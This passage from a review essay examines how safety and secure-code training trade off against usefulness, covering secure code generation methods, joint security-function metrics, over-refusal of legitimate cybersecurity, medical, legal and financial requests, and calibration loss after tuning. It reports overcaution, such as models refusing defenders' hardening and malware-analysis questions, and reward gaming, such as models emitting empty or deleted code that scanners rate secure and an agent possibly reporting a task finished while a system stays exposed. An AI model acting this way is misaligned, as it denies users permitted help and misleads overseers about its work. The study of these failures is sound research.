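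In 60 test scenarios, SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs from 59–70 percent to 89–93 percent, compared with the same instruction tuning without security data. He et al. describe this as security for free. But single-attempt HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. A drop of that size could be chance in one model, but that is less likely in all six. On MBPP, only CodeLlama got noticeably worse and Phi-2 improved by 5.6 points, so any general loss was small. SafeCoder did not reliably help with kinds of flaw that were missing from its training data. On those, Mistral improved by 9.7 points, but StarCoder 1B got 4.0 points worse.

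Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, avoid the shortage of real fixes by having the model produce its own flaws. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes programming tasks that are likely to bring out a particular weakness. The model in training attempts each task, and a scanner identifies the flawed programs. The model then receives the scanner's findings and fixes its code. The fixed program becomes the better answer in a preference pair and the flawed one the worse. Xu and colleagues train on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

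loss = − log σ( β · average log-probability per token of the better answer − β · the same average for the worse answer − γ ).

The constant γ sets how far the better program should score above the worse one. Because the model wrote both programs, this training should change its usual way of coding less than training it to imitate someone else's code would.

On its own, such training can make a model apply security measures where they don't belong. For example, a function that cleans up text for display on a web page may appear only in fixed programs, so a model might learn to use it everywhere, even in a program that just prints text to the screen. Xu and colleagues therefore add pairs for ordinary tasks in which the model's normal code is preferred to the security-fixed code. With both kinds of pairs, the share of flawed programs fell from 50.6 to 33.5 percent for Phi-3 mini and from 52.0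 to 26.0 percent for CodeLlama, and both models' average coding scores rose.

PurpCode teaches security rules more explicitly. In the first stage, the model writes out which rules apply to a request before it answers, and SFT uses only the responses that pass automatic checks. For example, when a task involves loading a YAML file, the model should choose the safe loading function over the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning then rewards secure code, correct programs, refusals of malicious requests and useful answers to basic security questions.

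Liu and colleagues corrected their reward for secure code because the model learned that writing no code always counts as secure. They now give 1 point for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for flawed code. The model still has some incentive to refuse difficult tasks. If its code for a task is secure 70 percent of the time, attempting the task earns 0.7 points on average, less than refusing. Training also includes ordinary programming problems and security questions, which counteract this incentive because refusing them earns nothing.

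### Removing the flaw by removing the function

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model that wrote the most secure code solved few ordinary programming problems. When they kept only a tenth of the pairs for ordinary tasks, 5.9 percent of the model's programs had a detected flaw, but it solved only 15.3 percent of ordinary problems. When they kept seven-tenths of the pairs, 25.6 percent of its programs had a detected flaw and it solved 45.1 percent of the problems.

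Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, give an example of this in a single program. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a program that creates files, each containing a random number. The program worked, but it used the folder name it received without checking it, which could let an attacker write files elsewhere on the computer. They then applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers the choice of tokens toward secure code while the model writes. The new program had no flaw because it did nothing, containing only import lines and the name of a function with no code inside.

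Security and function therefore have to be measured on the same programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the strict version of this joint measure, in which a program counts only if it passes every functional test and every security test. Other studies replace the security tests with a scanner:

joint rate = programs that pass their tests and have no detected flaw / all programs.

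Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 pass their tests, and half of those are secure. The joint rate, meaning the share of all programs that both pass and are secure, is 30 percent. After secure-code training, 50 pass and 70 percent of those are secure, so the joint rate rises to 35 percent. The training was worthwhile by this measure, even though the model now solves fewer problems. If only 40 had passed, with 70 percent of them secure, the joint rate would have fallen to 28 percent.

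Measuring security alone could make the same training look much better. If the 50 programs that fail after training are all empty, a scanner would find nothing wrong with them and would rate 85 of the 100 programs secure, even though only 35 are both secure and useful.

Some studies let a model make several attempts at each task. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026), which applies task vectors to code models, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds on both counts. If a model writes n programs for a task and s of them are both working and secure, the estimate is

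1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With three good programs out of ten, the chance that two attempts include a good one is 1 − 21/45, or about 53 percent. One program has to meet both conditions. A working but flawed program and a secure but broken one do not add up to a success.

### Joint results

Dai and colleagues applied this measure to four methods on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. SafeCoder and the earlier SVEN retrain the model, CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses tokens, and PromSec rewrites the prompt. A program counted as secure only if none of three scanners found a flaw in it. On the first set, BigCodeBench, every method substantially lowered the joint rate compared with the original models except CodeGuard+, which raised it for two models and lowered it for two others.

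PromSec was the only method they could apply to OpenAI's models, whose weights are not public. Its results follow the pattern of the example above, but with losses too large for the security gains to make up:

| Model on BigCodeBench | Programs that pass, before / after | Secure share of those, before / after | Joint rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8 / 31.7 | 63.4 / 77.3 | 32.2 / 24.5 |
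| GPT-4o | 60.4 / 46.2 | 62.4 / 77.0 | 37.7 / 35.6 |

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that originally worked but had a security flaw, then became secure but stopped working. The model had removed the code containing the flaw in 60 percent of the 20 cases with SafeCoder, 75 percent of the 69 with SVEN, and 92 percent of the 63 with PromSec. In a few of the SVEN cases, the model wrote nonsense, such as the same word over and over.

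However, removing flawed code explains only part of the damage. SafeCoder also broke 28 percent of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had been both working and secure. The scanners had found no flaws in these programs, so the training must have made the model worse at programming more generally.

The joint measure also depends on how accurately the scanners detect flaws. Dai and colleagues checked about 40 programs by hand and found real flaws in 21. CodeQL, the scanner most earlier studies relied on, caught two of them, Bandit caught three, and Bearer caught nine, so the published joint rates are probably too high. Two language models that the researchers tried as scanners caught nearly all the flaws but also flagged almost every sound program.

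A strict joint rate can be too harsh in another way, since a program that fails one test in ten may need only a small correction. Dai and colleagues add a score that gives a secure program partial credit:

credit = ( e^p − 1 ) / ( e − 1 ),

where p is the share of tests it passes. A secure program that passes 90 percent of its tests gets 0.85, one that passes half gets 0.38, and a flawed one gets nothing. Even on this scale, GPT-3.5 with PromSec fell from 0.44 to 0.38.

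More recent studies confirm that the older methods do poorly. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that only about 10 percent of SafeCoder's programs were both secure and working, although CodeQL alone rated more than half of them secure. Liu and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5 14B:

| Test (%) | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
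| Secure and working programs (CWEval, Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Harmless security requests answered (CyberSecEval) | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 |

SafeCoder nearly matched PurpCode on security alone but more than halved the joint rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeCoder, because He and colleagues designed it for training a base model and wrote that it did not cover models already tuned to follow instructions, like the one tested here. The joint gains of ProSec and PurpCode are also uncertain, because all the CWEval scores are multiples of 4, which suggests a test of about 25 problems. PurpCode's advantage over the original model may come from a single problem.

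Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that earlier training methods lowered a combined score for security and function by 14 to 54 percent, while their own method raised it by about 10 percent. They train a reward model to detect flaws, and code it classifies as secure earns 2 points. To discourage the model from deleting code, they give a program 1 point if it is at most 30 percent shorter or 50 percent longer than the version the model wrote before training. A program less than half as long as that version loses 2 points, which cancels the reward for security. The model also earns up to 1 point for keeping the program's structure similar.

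These rewards stand in for functional tests, which would take a lot of work to write for 24,000 tasks. They can't detect every deletion, because a model could remove one essential line from a 40-line program and still get the full point for length.

Training may not always be necessary to make generated code more secure. Xu and colleagues saw that models could often fix flaws in their own code once the flaws were identified, which suggests that the models already contained relevant knowledge that had gone unused. In 2024, He and colleagues found that simply asking for secure code made little difference. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemma 4, and found that an instruction to write secure code improved security with almost no effect on whether the code worked. More elaborate guidance sometimes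 led the models away from the task. One method that adds security advice to the prompt produced fewer working programs, which offset much of its security gain.

### Refusals of legitimate security work

Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. An analyst removing malware from a server has to know how it hides there, and so does the person who wrote it. A model trained to refuse such questions may therefore refuse both.

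Meta's CyberSecEval 2, from 2024, measures over-refusal in cybersecurity. Its false refusal rate is the share of 750 harmless requests that a model refuses, all of which could pass for requests to help with an attack. When Liu and colleagues used this test in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to answer 3.9 percent appropriately, DeepSeek-R1 6.0 percent, o4-mini 7.5 percent and Qwen3 32B 22.5 percent. The researchers gave every model the same safety instructions, which may have made some of them more cautious than usual.

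Their controlled experiment shows that training can move this rate in either direction. Qwen2.5 14B started at 9.9 percent, rose to 73.7 percent with SafeCoder and fell to 2.1 percent with PurpCode. Liu and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder's apparent safety depended largely on over-refusal. That may overstate the role of over-refusal, because the judge model also counted irrelevant and unsafe answers as failures, and SafeCoder's security data consist of programs rather than refusals. Some of the failures could be bad answers from a damaged model, but the same model still answered 97.6 percent of a set of basic security questions appropriately, so general damage can't easily explain all of them.

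Requests from people at work give a better idea of the practical loss. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 prompts, all from legitimate defensive work at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. All three models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe current models.

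Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a system), 34.3 percent about malware analysis and 22.7 percent about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about reading logs. The researchers found refusals by matching phrases in the answers, and they counted hedged answers, such as generic advice and suggestions to consult a professional, as well as outright refusals.

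Campbell and colleagues call security-sensitive vocabulary the main predictor of refusal. The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others. But these percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals involved prompts without them. The researchers' own test also suggests that refusals depend on more than these words. They trained classifiers to predict refusals and measured how often each scored a refused prompt higher than an answered one. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole prompt did so 83 percent of the time, while one that used only the sensitive words and any mention of permission did so 57 percent of the time, not much better than guessing.

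Models refused 21.8 percent of prompts in which students mentioned the competition or their role as defenders, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. Because a model cannot check whether these statements are true, a developer that wants to treat defenders differently has to verify who they are outside the conversation.

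### Tiered access for vetted defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved security workers more permissive access to its models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol for work such as investigating incidents and managing vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better on certain security tasks.

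OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack or getting past a login. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Sol responded to 1.5 percent of these requests with its outer safeguards and 2 percent without them, while Cyber responded to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed Sol's response rate, so nearly all of its refusals on this test came from its own training.

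The 95 percent figure also suggests that the model withheld much of the missing help rather than losing the ability to give it, although OpenAI's extra training may also have taught it new skills. The test counts responses whether or not they are correct. It also covers only the most sensitive requests, so the 1.5 percent figure doesn't measure how often Sol helps with everyday defensive work.

OpenAI restricted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, further. The public version, released in September 2026, could review code for flaws and patch them but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Defenders use such exploits to check that a flaw is real and that a patch has fixed it. OpenAI planned to give trusted Daybreak users access to more complex work later.

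Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that the company limited access to prevent both malicious use and unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get prohibited cyber help from it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. The 91.5 percent figure measures only how well the refusals hold up against misuse, not how many defenders the model refuses because of the same training. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, written about the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, acknowledges that safeguards may affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusts the safeguards.

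Campbell and colleagues, who include security engineers at Scale AI, object that such restrictions mainly hinder defenders. Attackers can use models without safety training, while defenders in an organization usually have to use approved models and may need an answer during an attack. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for automated agents. If a model refuses one step of an agent's response to a break-in, the agent might report that it has finished while the system is still exposed.

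Tiered access addresses this complaint for defenders who are approved. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large security company can meet the last criterion more easily than the only administrator at a small hospital, who may need the help just as much.

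## Caution and accuracy in medical, legal and financial answers

OpenAI can verify a security worker's identity before giving them a less restricted model. A parent asking about a dose or a tenant asking about an eviction notice usually goes through no such check, so the answer depends only on how the question is worded. Alignment training can make a model withhold useful answers to such questions, sound more certain than it should, or both.

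### Where the caution comes from

If raters prefer medical answers that include a disclaimer or a suggestion to see a doctor, preference tuning trains the model to add them whether or not the question calls for them. InstructGPT's evasive reply about the cannonball probably arose in a similar way.

However, raters do not always reward caution. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work finding that reward models often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct. Preference tuning could therefore add a disclaimer to an answer while making the answer itself more assertive.

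Safety training makes models more cautious about certain words. "How much acetaminophen is dangerous for a toddler?" could come from someone planning harm, but more likely comes from a parent who has just found an open bottle. "How do people hide money in a divorce?" could come from the spouse hiding it or the one looking for it. If most training examples containing such words end in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse because of the words themselves, as seems to have happened to some extent with the student teams defending computer systems.

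Written policies are a third source. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety rules for law on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which cover unauthorized practice, and its rules for finance on the CFA Institute's code, which covers whether an investment suits the client. Both codes regulate human professionals. A model that followed them literally could decline to explain a tenant's notice because it has no license, or to tell a saver whether a fund suits him because it doesn't know his circumstances.

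### Refusals, deferrals, vague answers and wrong answers

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A useful answer would explain that regular ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys. Four kinds of reply fail to provide this:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give medical advice." |
| Deferral | "Please ask your doctor or pharmacist." |
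| Vague answer | "Some painkillers can interact with some blood pressure medicines." |
| Wrong answer | "Yes, these two have no known interaction." |

A referral is a failure only when it replaces the answer. The useful reply could also end by suggesting a pharmacist and lose nothing.

Grading schemes differ in which of these failures they detect. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a judge model a five-level scale, from a direct answer through hedging and partial help to a reply that shuts down the conversation. The scale measures only how much a reply withholds, so the wrong answer about ibuprofen would get the best score.

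The same term can also mean different things. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients. It uses "clinical over-refusal" for any failure to label a partly supported recommendation as such. That includes calling the recommendation fully supported, which most people would describe as too little caution.

To separate withheld answers from wrong ones, one can split the score into two factors:

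correct answers / all questions = share answered × accuracy when answering.

Suppose a model answers all 200 questions on a medical exam and gets 140 right, a score of 70 percent. After safety training, it leaves 50 questions unanswered and gets 105 of the other 150 right. Its score falls to 52.5 percent, but it is still right on 70 percent of the questions it answers. If it had answered all 200 and got 105 right, its score would be the same, but the whole drop would come from wrong answers.

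The split can mislead when the model refuses particular kinds of question. Suppose the model answers 150 questions and gets 90 right, and the 50 it refused were all easy ones that it used to get right. It would have had 90 of the other 150 right before training too, so its 60 percent accuracy would look like lost knowledge even though the model had lost none. The safest comparison uses only the questions that the model answered both before and after training.

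In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) report both how often models answered and how often those answers were right. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" With the full questions, the models answered 98.3 percent and got 60.9 percent of those right, or 59.9 percent of all questions. With the detail missing, they answered 66.3 percent and got 48.0 percent of those right, or 31.8 percent of all questions.

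The overall score fell by 28 points. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9 percent, answering fewer questions would have lowered the score by about 19.5 points. Roughly two-thirds of the fall therefore came from models asking for the missing detail, which was usually the right thing to do. The rest came from bad guesses. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right.

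### PolicyAlign: safety tuning in three professions

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested how safety training affects professional skill. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been aligned, so their results show the effect of additional safety training.

For each field, a stronger model reads the written policy and invents requests that violate it. The model in training answers each request without seeing the policy. A second copy, called the teacher, reads the policy along with the same request and answer, and gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training minimizes

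loss = Σ KL( π( next token | request, answer so far ) ‖ π_teacher( next token | policy, request, answer so far ) ).

This on-policy training moves the model's output toward what it would write with the policy in its prompt, so the prompt no longer needs to include the policy.

The researchers keep only the requests where the policy makes the most difference. They take the model's usual answer and the answer it gives when shown the policy, then score the request by how much less probable the second answer is when the policy is absent. If the average log-probability per token is −0.4 for the usual answer and −1.6 for the guided one, the request scores 1.2. Requests that the model already handles safely score near zero, so the researchers discard them.

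They compared this method with SFT on safe answers written by the stronger model:

| Test (%) | Before | SFT | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 58.9 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| FinanceBench (questions about companies' finances) | 42.0 | 35.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmless financial requests answered | 99.9 | 85.6 | 99.3 |

In law, the PolicyAlign model answered 98.5 percent of harmless requests and scored 42.0 percent on LEXam, a set of law school exam questions. Wu and colleagues write that SFT lowered legal skill, but they use only charts to show the size of that loss and the results for MedMCQA, a second medical test.

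PolicyAlign also made the models safer. GPT-4o rated their answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the average fell from 1.75 to 1.10 in medicine, from 3.94 to 2.08 in law and from 4.29 to 2.21 in finance.

The losses from SFT are less certain than they look in the table. Its MedQA score, 45.95 percent, has the same digits as its score on a general exam in another of the paper's experiments, so one of the two may be a copying error. The FinanceBench scores match 63 and 53 correct answers out of 150. If the test had 150 questions, the drop could easily be due to chance.

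It is also unclear whether SFT removed any financial knowledge. The SFT model answered 85.6 percent of harmless financial requests. If it answered the same share of FinanceBench questions and was as accurate as before on those, its score would be

42.0 × 85.63 / 99.94 = 36.0 percent,

which is almost the score it actually got. Questions about company accounts give a model less reason to refuse than the requests used to test over-refusal, so the true refusal rate was probably lower. But Wu and colleagues did not report it, and without it the drop cannot count as lost knowledge.

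The math results are better evidence that SFT did more than add refusals. When the researchers trained the same model on a general safety policy, SFT lowered its score on 500 competition problems from 53.4 to 40.4 percent, while the PolicyAlign version scored 54.2 percent. Few of those problems could be mistaken for harmful requests. The model may have lost some skill, or it may have learned from the short safety answers to show less of its work.

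Wu and colleagues evaluated their own method and chose how to build the SFT comparison. Three reinforcement learning methods by other researchers scored well above SFT on the same math problems, between 47.6 and 52.6 percent. The advantage may therefore come mainly from training on the model's own answers, as in the Norwegian and *CroCo* experiments, and only a little from using a written policy.

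### How often models refuse health questions

Recent models rarely refuse ordinary health questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. It counted a refusal only when the model declined outright and gave no useful information, which leaves out deferrals and vague answers. GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of questions, GPT-5.4 0.06 percent and o4-mini 0.03 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. No model refused anything in English. Most of GPT-4o's refusals were in Zulu, where it refused 2.0 percent of questions, and Swahili, where it refused 1.5 percent.

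According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench uses physician-written rubrics to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations. Rubrics can assess hedging better than a fixed answer key because physicians can write them to reward a hedge when the evidence is unsettled and penalize the same words when it is clear. The survey reports that the best models doubled their average scores within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

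*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health. Eighteen never refused. Claude Fable 5 refused three times and Claude Opus 5 ten times, mostly when the question concerned psychiatric medication or came from a clinician asking about patient care. Refusals scored close to zero, but excluding them changed neither model's score by more than its margin of error.

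Refusals are far more common when a harmless question resembles a harmful one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, had a model rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests as harmless ones. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least four of seven safety classifiers rated it harmless, which left 31,920. They then gave the prompts to 30 models. The table shows how often five of the models refused prompts in the hardest subset, in total and for three of its seven topics:

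| Model | All topics | Biological or chemical harm | Medical misinformation | Unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 83.5 | 68.3 | 52.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 60.8 | 25.6 | 70.0 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 20.7 | 61.7 | 52.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.4 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These rates are weak evidence of how often users meet a refusal, because the hardest subset consists of prompts that at least 10 of the 30 models had refused. That selection guaranteed an average refusal rate of at least 33 percent, and the actual rate was 42 percent. Some of the prompts may also deserve caution, since up to three of the seven classifiers could have flagged them.

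The differences between models are more informative, because every model got the same prompts. Claude Haiku refused most often on biological and chemical topics, where refusals can hinder research, while Mistral Medium refused most often on mental abuse and medical advice. These patterns probably reflect what each developer chose to train its model to refuse. Four of the five medical expert models refused less than 15 percent of the prompts, but specialized training may also have made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

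### Medical disclaimers have become rare

Disclaimers telling users that a model is no substitute for a professional have become less common, though they should have become more common if alignment training steadily made models more cautious. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each model 500 questions that patients had typed into search engines, repeating each question three times. The average share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3 percent for the 2022 model, 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

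The study counted as disclaimers only statements about the model itself, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice." It did not count advice to see a doctor, which could have stayed common while disclaimers disappeared.

The trend also depends on which models represent each year. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model for 2022. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers, compared with 7.3 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a single model accounts for most of that year's average. The rates for 2025 were more consistently low, with none of the four models above 2.1 percent.

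Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 average can't include Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they report gave disclaimers for 26 percent of skin images, 27 percent of mammograms and 69 percent of chest X-rays. With Gemini included, the average for the four models would be about 10 percent.

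GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions. This suggests that disclaimers followed the sensitivity of the topic more than the harm an error could cause. In answers about medical images, however, disclaimers were more common for serious findings than for normal ones.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer. This would remind users that they are not talking to a doctor, but it could not help them identify which answers to doubt, because it would appear on all of them. A hedge can do that only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

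### Confidence after alignment

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × | accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group |.

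Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard historical reference on calibration loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

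Tests of newer models have found the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU exam questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but increased calibration error by 0.131. Using the chat template added another 0.027 to the error. The increase in calibration error was smallest in Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and largest in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421.

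The formula for preference tuning shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives dose A a probability of 70 percent and dose B 30 percent, and in such cases its first choice is right 70 percent of the time. SFT on a representative set of answers would leave these probabilities unchanged, because its loss is lowest when they match how often each answer occurs. But if a reward model scores A one point higher than B and β = 0.2, preference tuning raises the probability of A to 99.7 percent. The model still chooses A, so it is still right 70 percent of the time, but it is now far too confident.

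*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the three stages of Zephyr and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version after DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards seems to have a similar effect, since *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it made models more overconfident on math problems.

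Someone deciding whether to trust an answer most needs to know how often very confident answers are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models about 22,000 trivia questions and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show what share of the answers with at least 95 percent confidence were wrong.

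| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Confident answers wrong, base | Confident answers wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 | 41.6 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 | 37.9 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 45.6 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 | 47.6 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0 | 43.4 | 3.7 | 23.5 |

When the base models gave an answer with 95 percent confidence, they were correct about 95 percent of the time. After tuning, between a tenth and a quarter of the answers given with that confidence were wrong. Repeating the question did not reliably expose these errors, because the tuned models gave the same false answer every time in 68.4 percent of cases.

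Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but their counts only partly support this. In a separate test, Llama 3 8B's confident errors rose after tuning from 18 to 637 with the chat template, but only to 108 without it. In Mistral 7B, the template accounted for about half of the additional errors. The drop in accuracy may have a similar cause, since the base models were given solved examples and the tuned models were not required to answer in the same form. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher accuracy after tuning and a much smaller effect of the template, but their questions were multiple-choice.

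The results are mixed. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's calibration got worse after it was rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers, but not by a statistically significant amount. In medicine, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US licensing questions a probability of about 96 percent, they were right 93 percent of the time. At the same stated probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55 percent of the time. Because this compares two different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it shows that calibration can differ greatly within one product line.

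Two methods partly correct models' overconfidence. Models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore moved the answer into the user's message before asking how likely it was to be correct, which lowered calibration error by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked. Huang and colleagues changed DPO so that it stops widening the gap between two answers when the model is uncertain, which removed up to 35 percent of confident errors.

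Most users see only an answer's wording, not a probability that it is correct. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for those without one, so hedges were only a weak sign of error. The models were also wrong more often on specialized questions (57.4 percent) than on general ones (34.0 percent). The specialized set had only 28 clinical questions and two legal ones, so it is weak evidence about medicine or law.

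### When caution is worth its cost

The argument for caution is that a confident error can do more harm than no answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c, answering is worthwhile when

p > c / (1 + c),

where p is the chance of being right. If an error costs as much as a correct answer gains, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If a wrong dose is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, it should be at least 95 percent sure.

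As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, many benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by always guessing. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to get models that guess.

The rule also works only if p is accurate. With c = 19, confident answers would have been worth an average of +0.48 each from Qwen3's 8B base model and −4.1 each from the tuned version. These were trivia questions, so the numbers do not transfer to medicine. But they show that a loss of calibration makes it harder to be cautious selectively, so a developer is left with cruder methods, such as refusing whole topics.

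The argument against caution is that refusals can also do harm, which safety tests don't measure. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, warns that a refusal can add to someone's distress or make it harder to find care. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither study measured how often this happens or compared the health of people who got an answer with that of people who didn't. The calibration studies didn't measure the harm from confident errors either, because they counted mistakes without following anyone who acted on them.

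Safer models do not always refuse more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. On average, the models refused 11.9 percent of the harmless instructions, and this rate did not correlate significantly with how often they carried out harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent of the harmless instructions, while other Claude models that rarely carried out harmful ones refused fewer. Within a single family of safe models, however, the more conservative versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

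Evidence about caution is much stronger for medicine than for law or finance. The medical results come from several independent groups and dozens of models, including recent commercial ones, and cover refusals, disclaimers and exam scores. The legal and financial results here come from Wu and colleagues' tests of one seven-billion-parameter model. In those tests, SFT could make the model refuse one in seven harmless financial requests, and another method could avoid this. We still don't know from these results how often current commercial models refuse or defer on legal and financial questions, or how often their answers are wrong.

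## Biology and chemistry under safety restrictions

Developers restrict biology and chemistry more tightly than everyday medical questions because help with a biological weapon could harm thousands of people, while a wrong dose can harm one patient. These restrictions affect scientists whose work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of such work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

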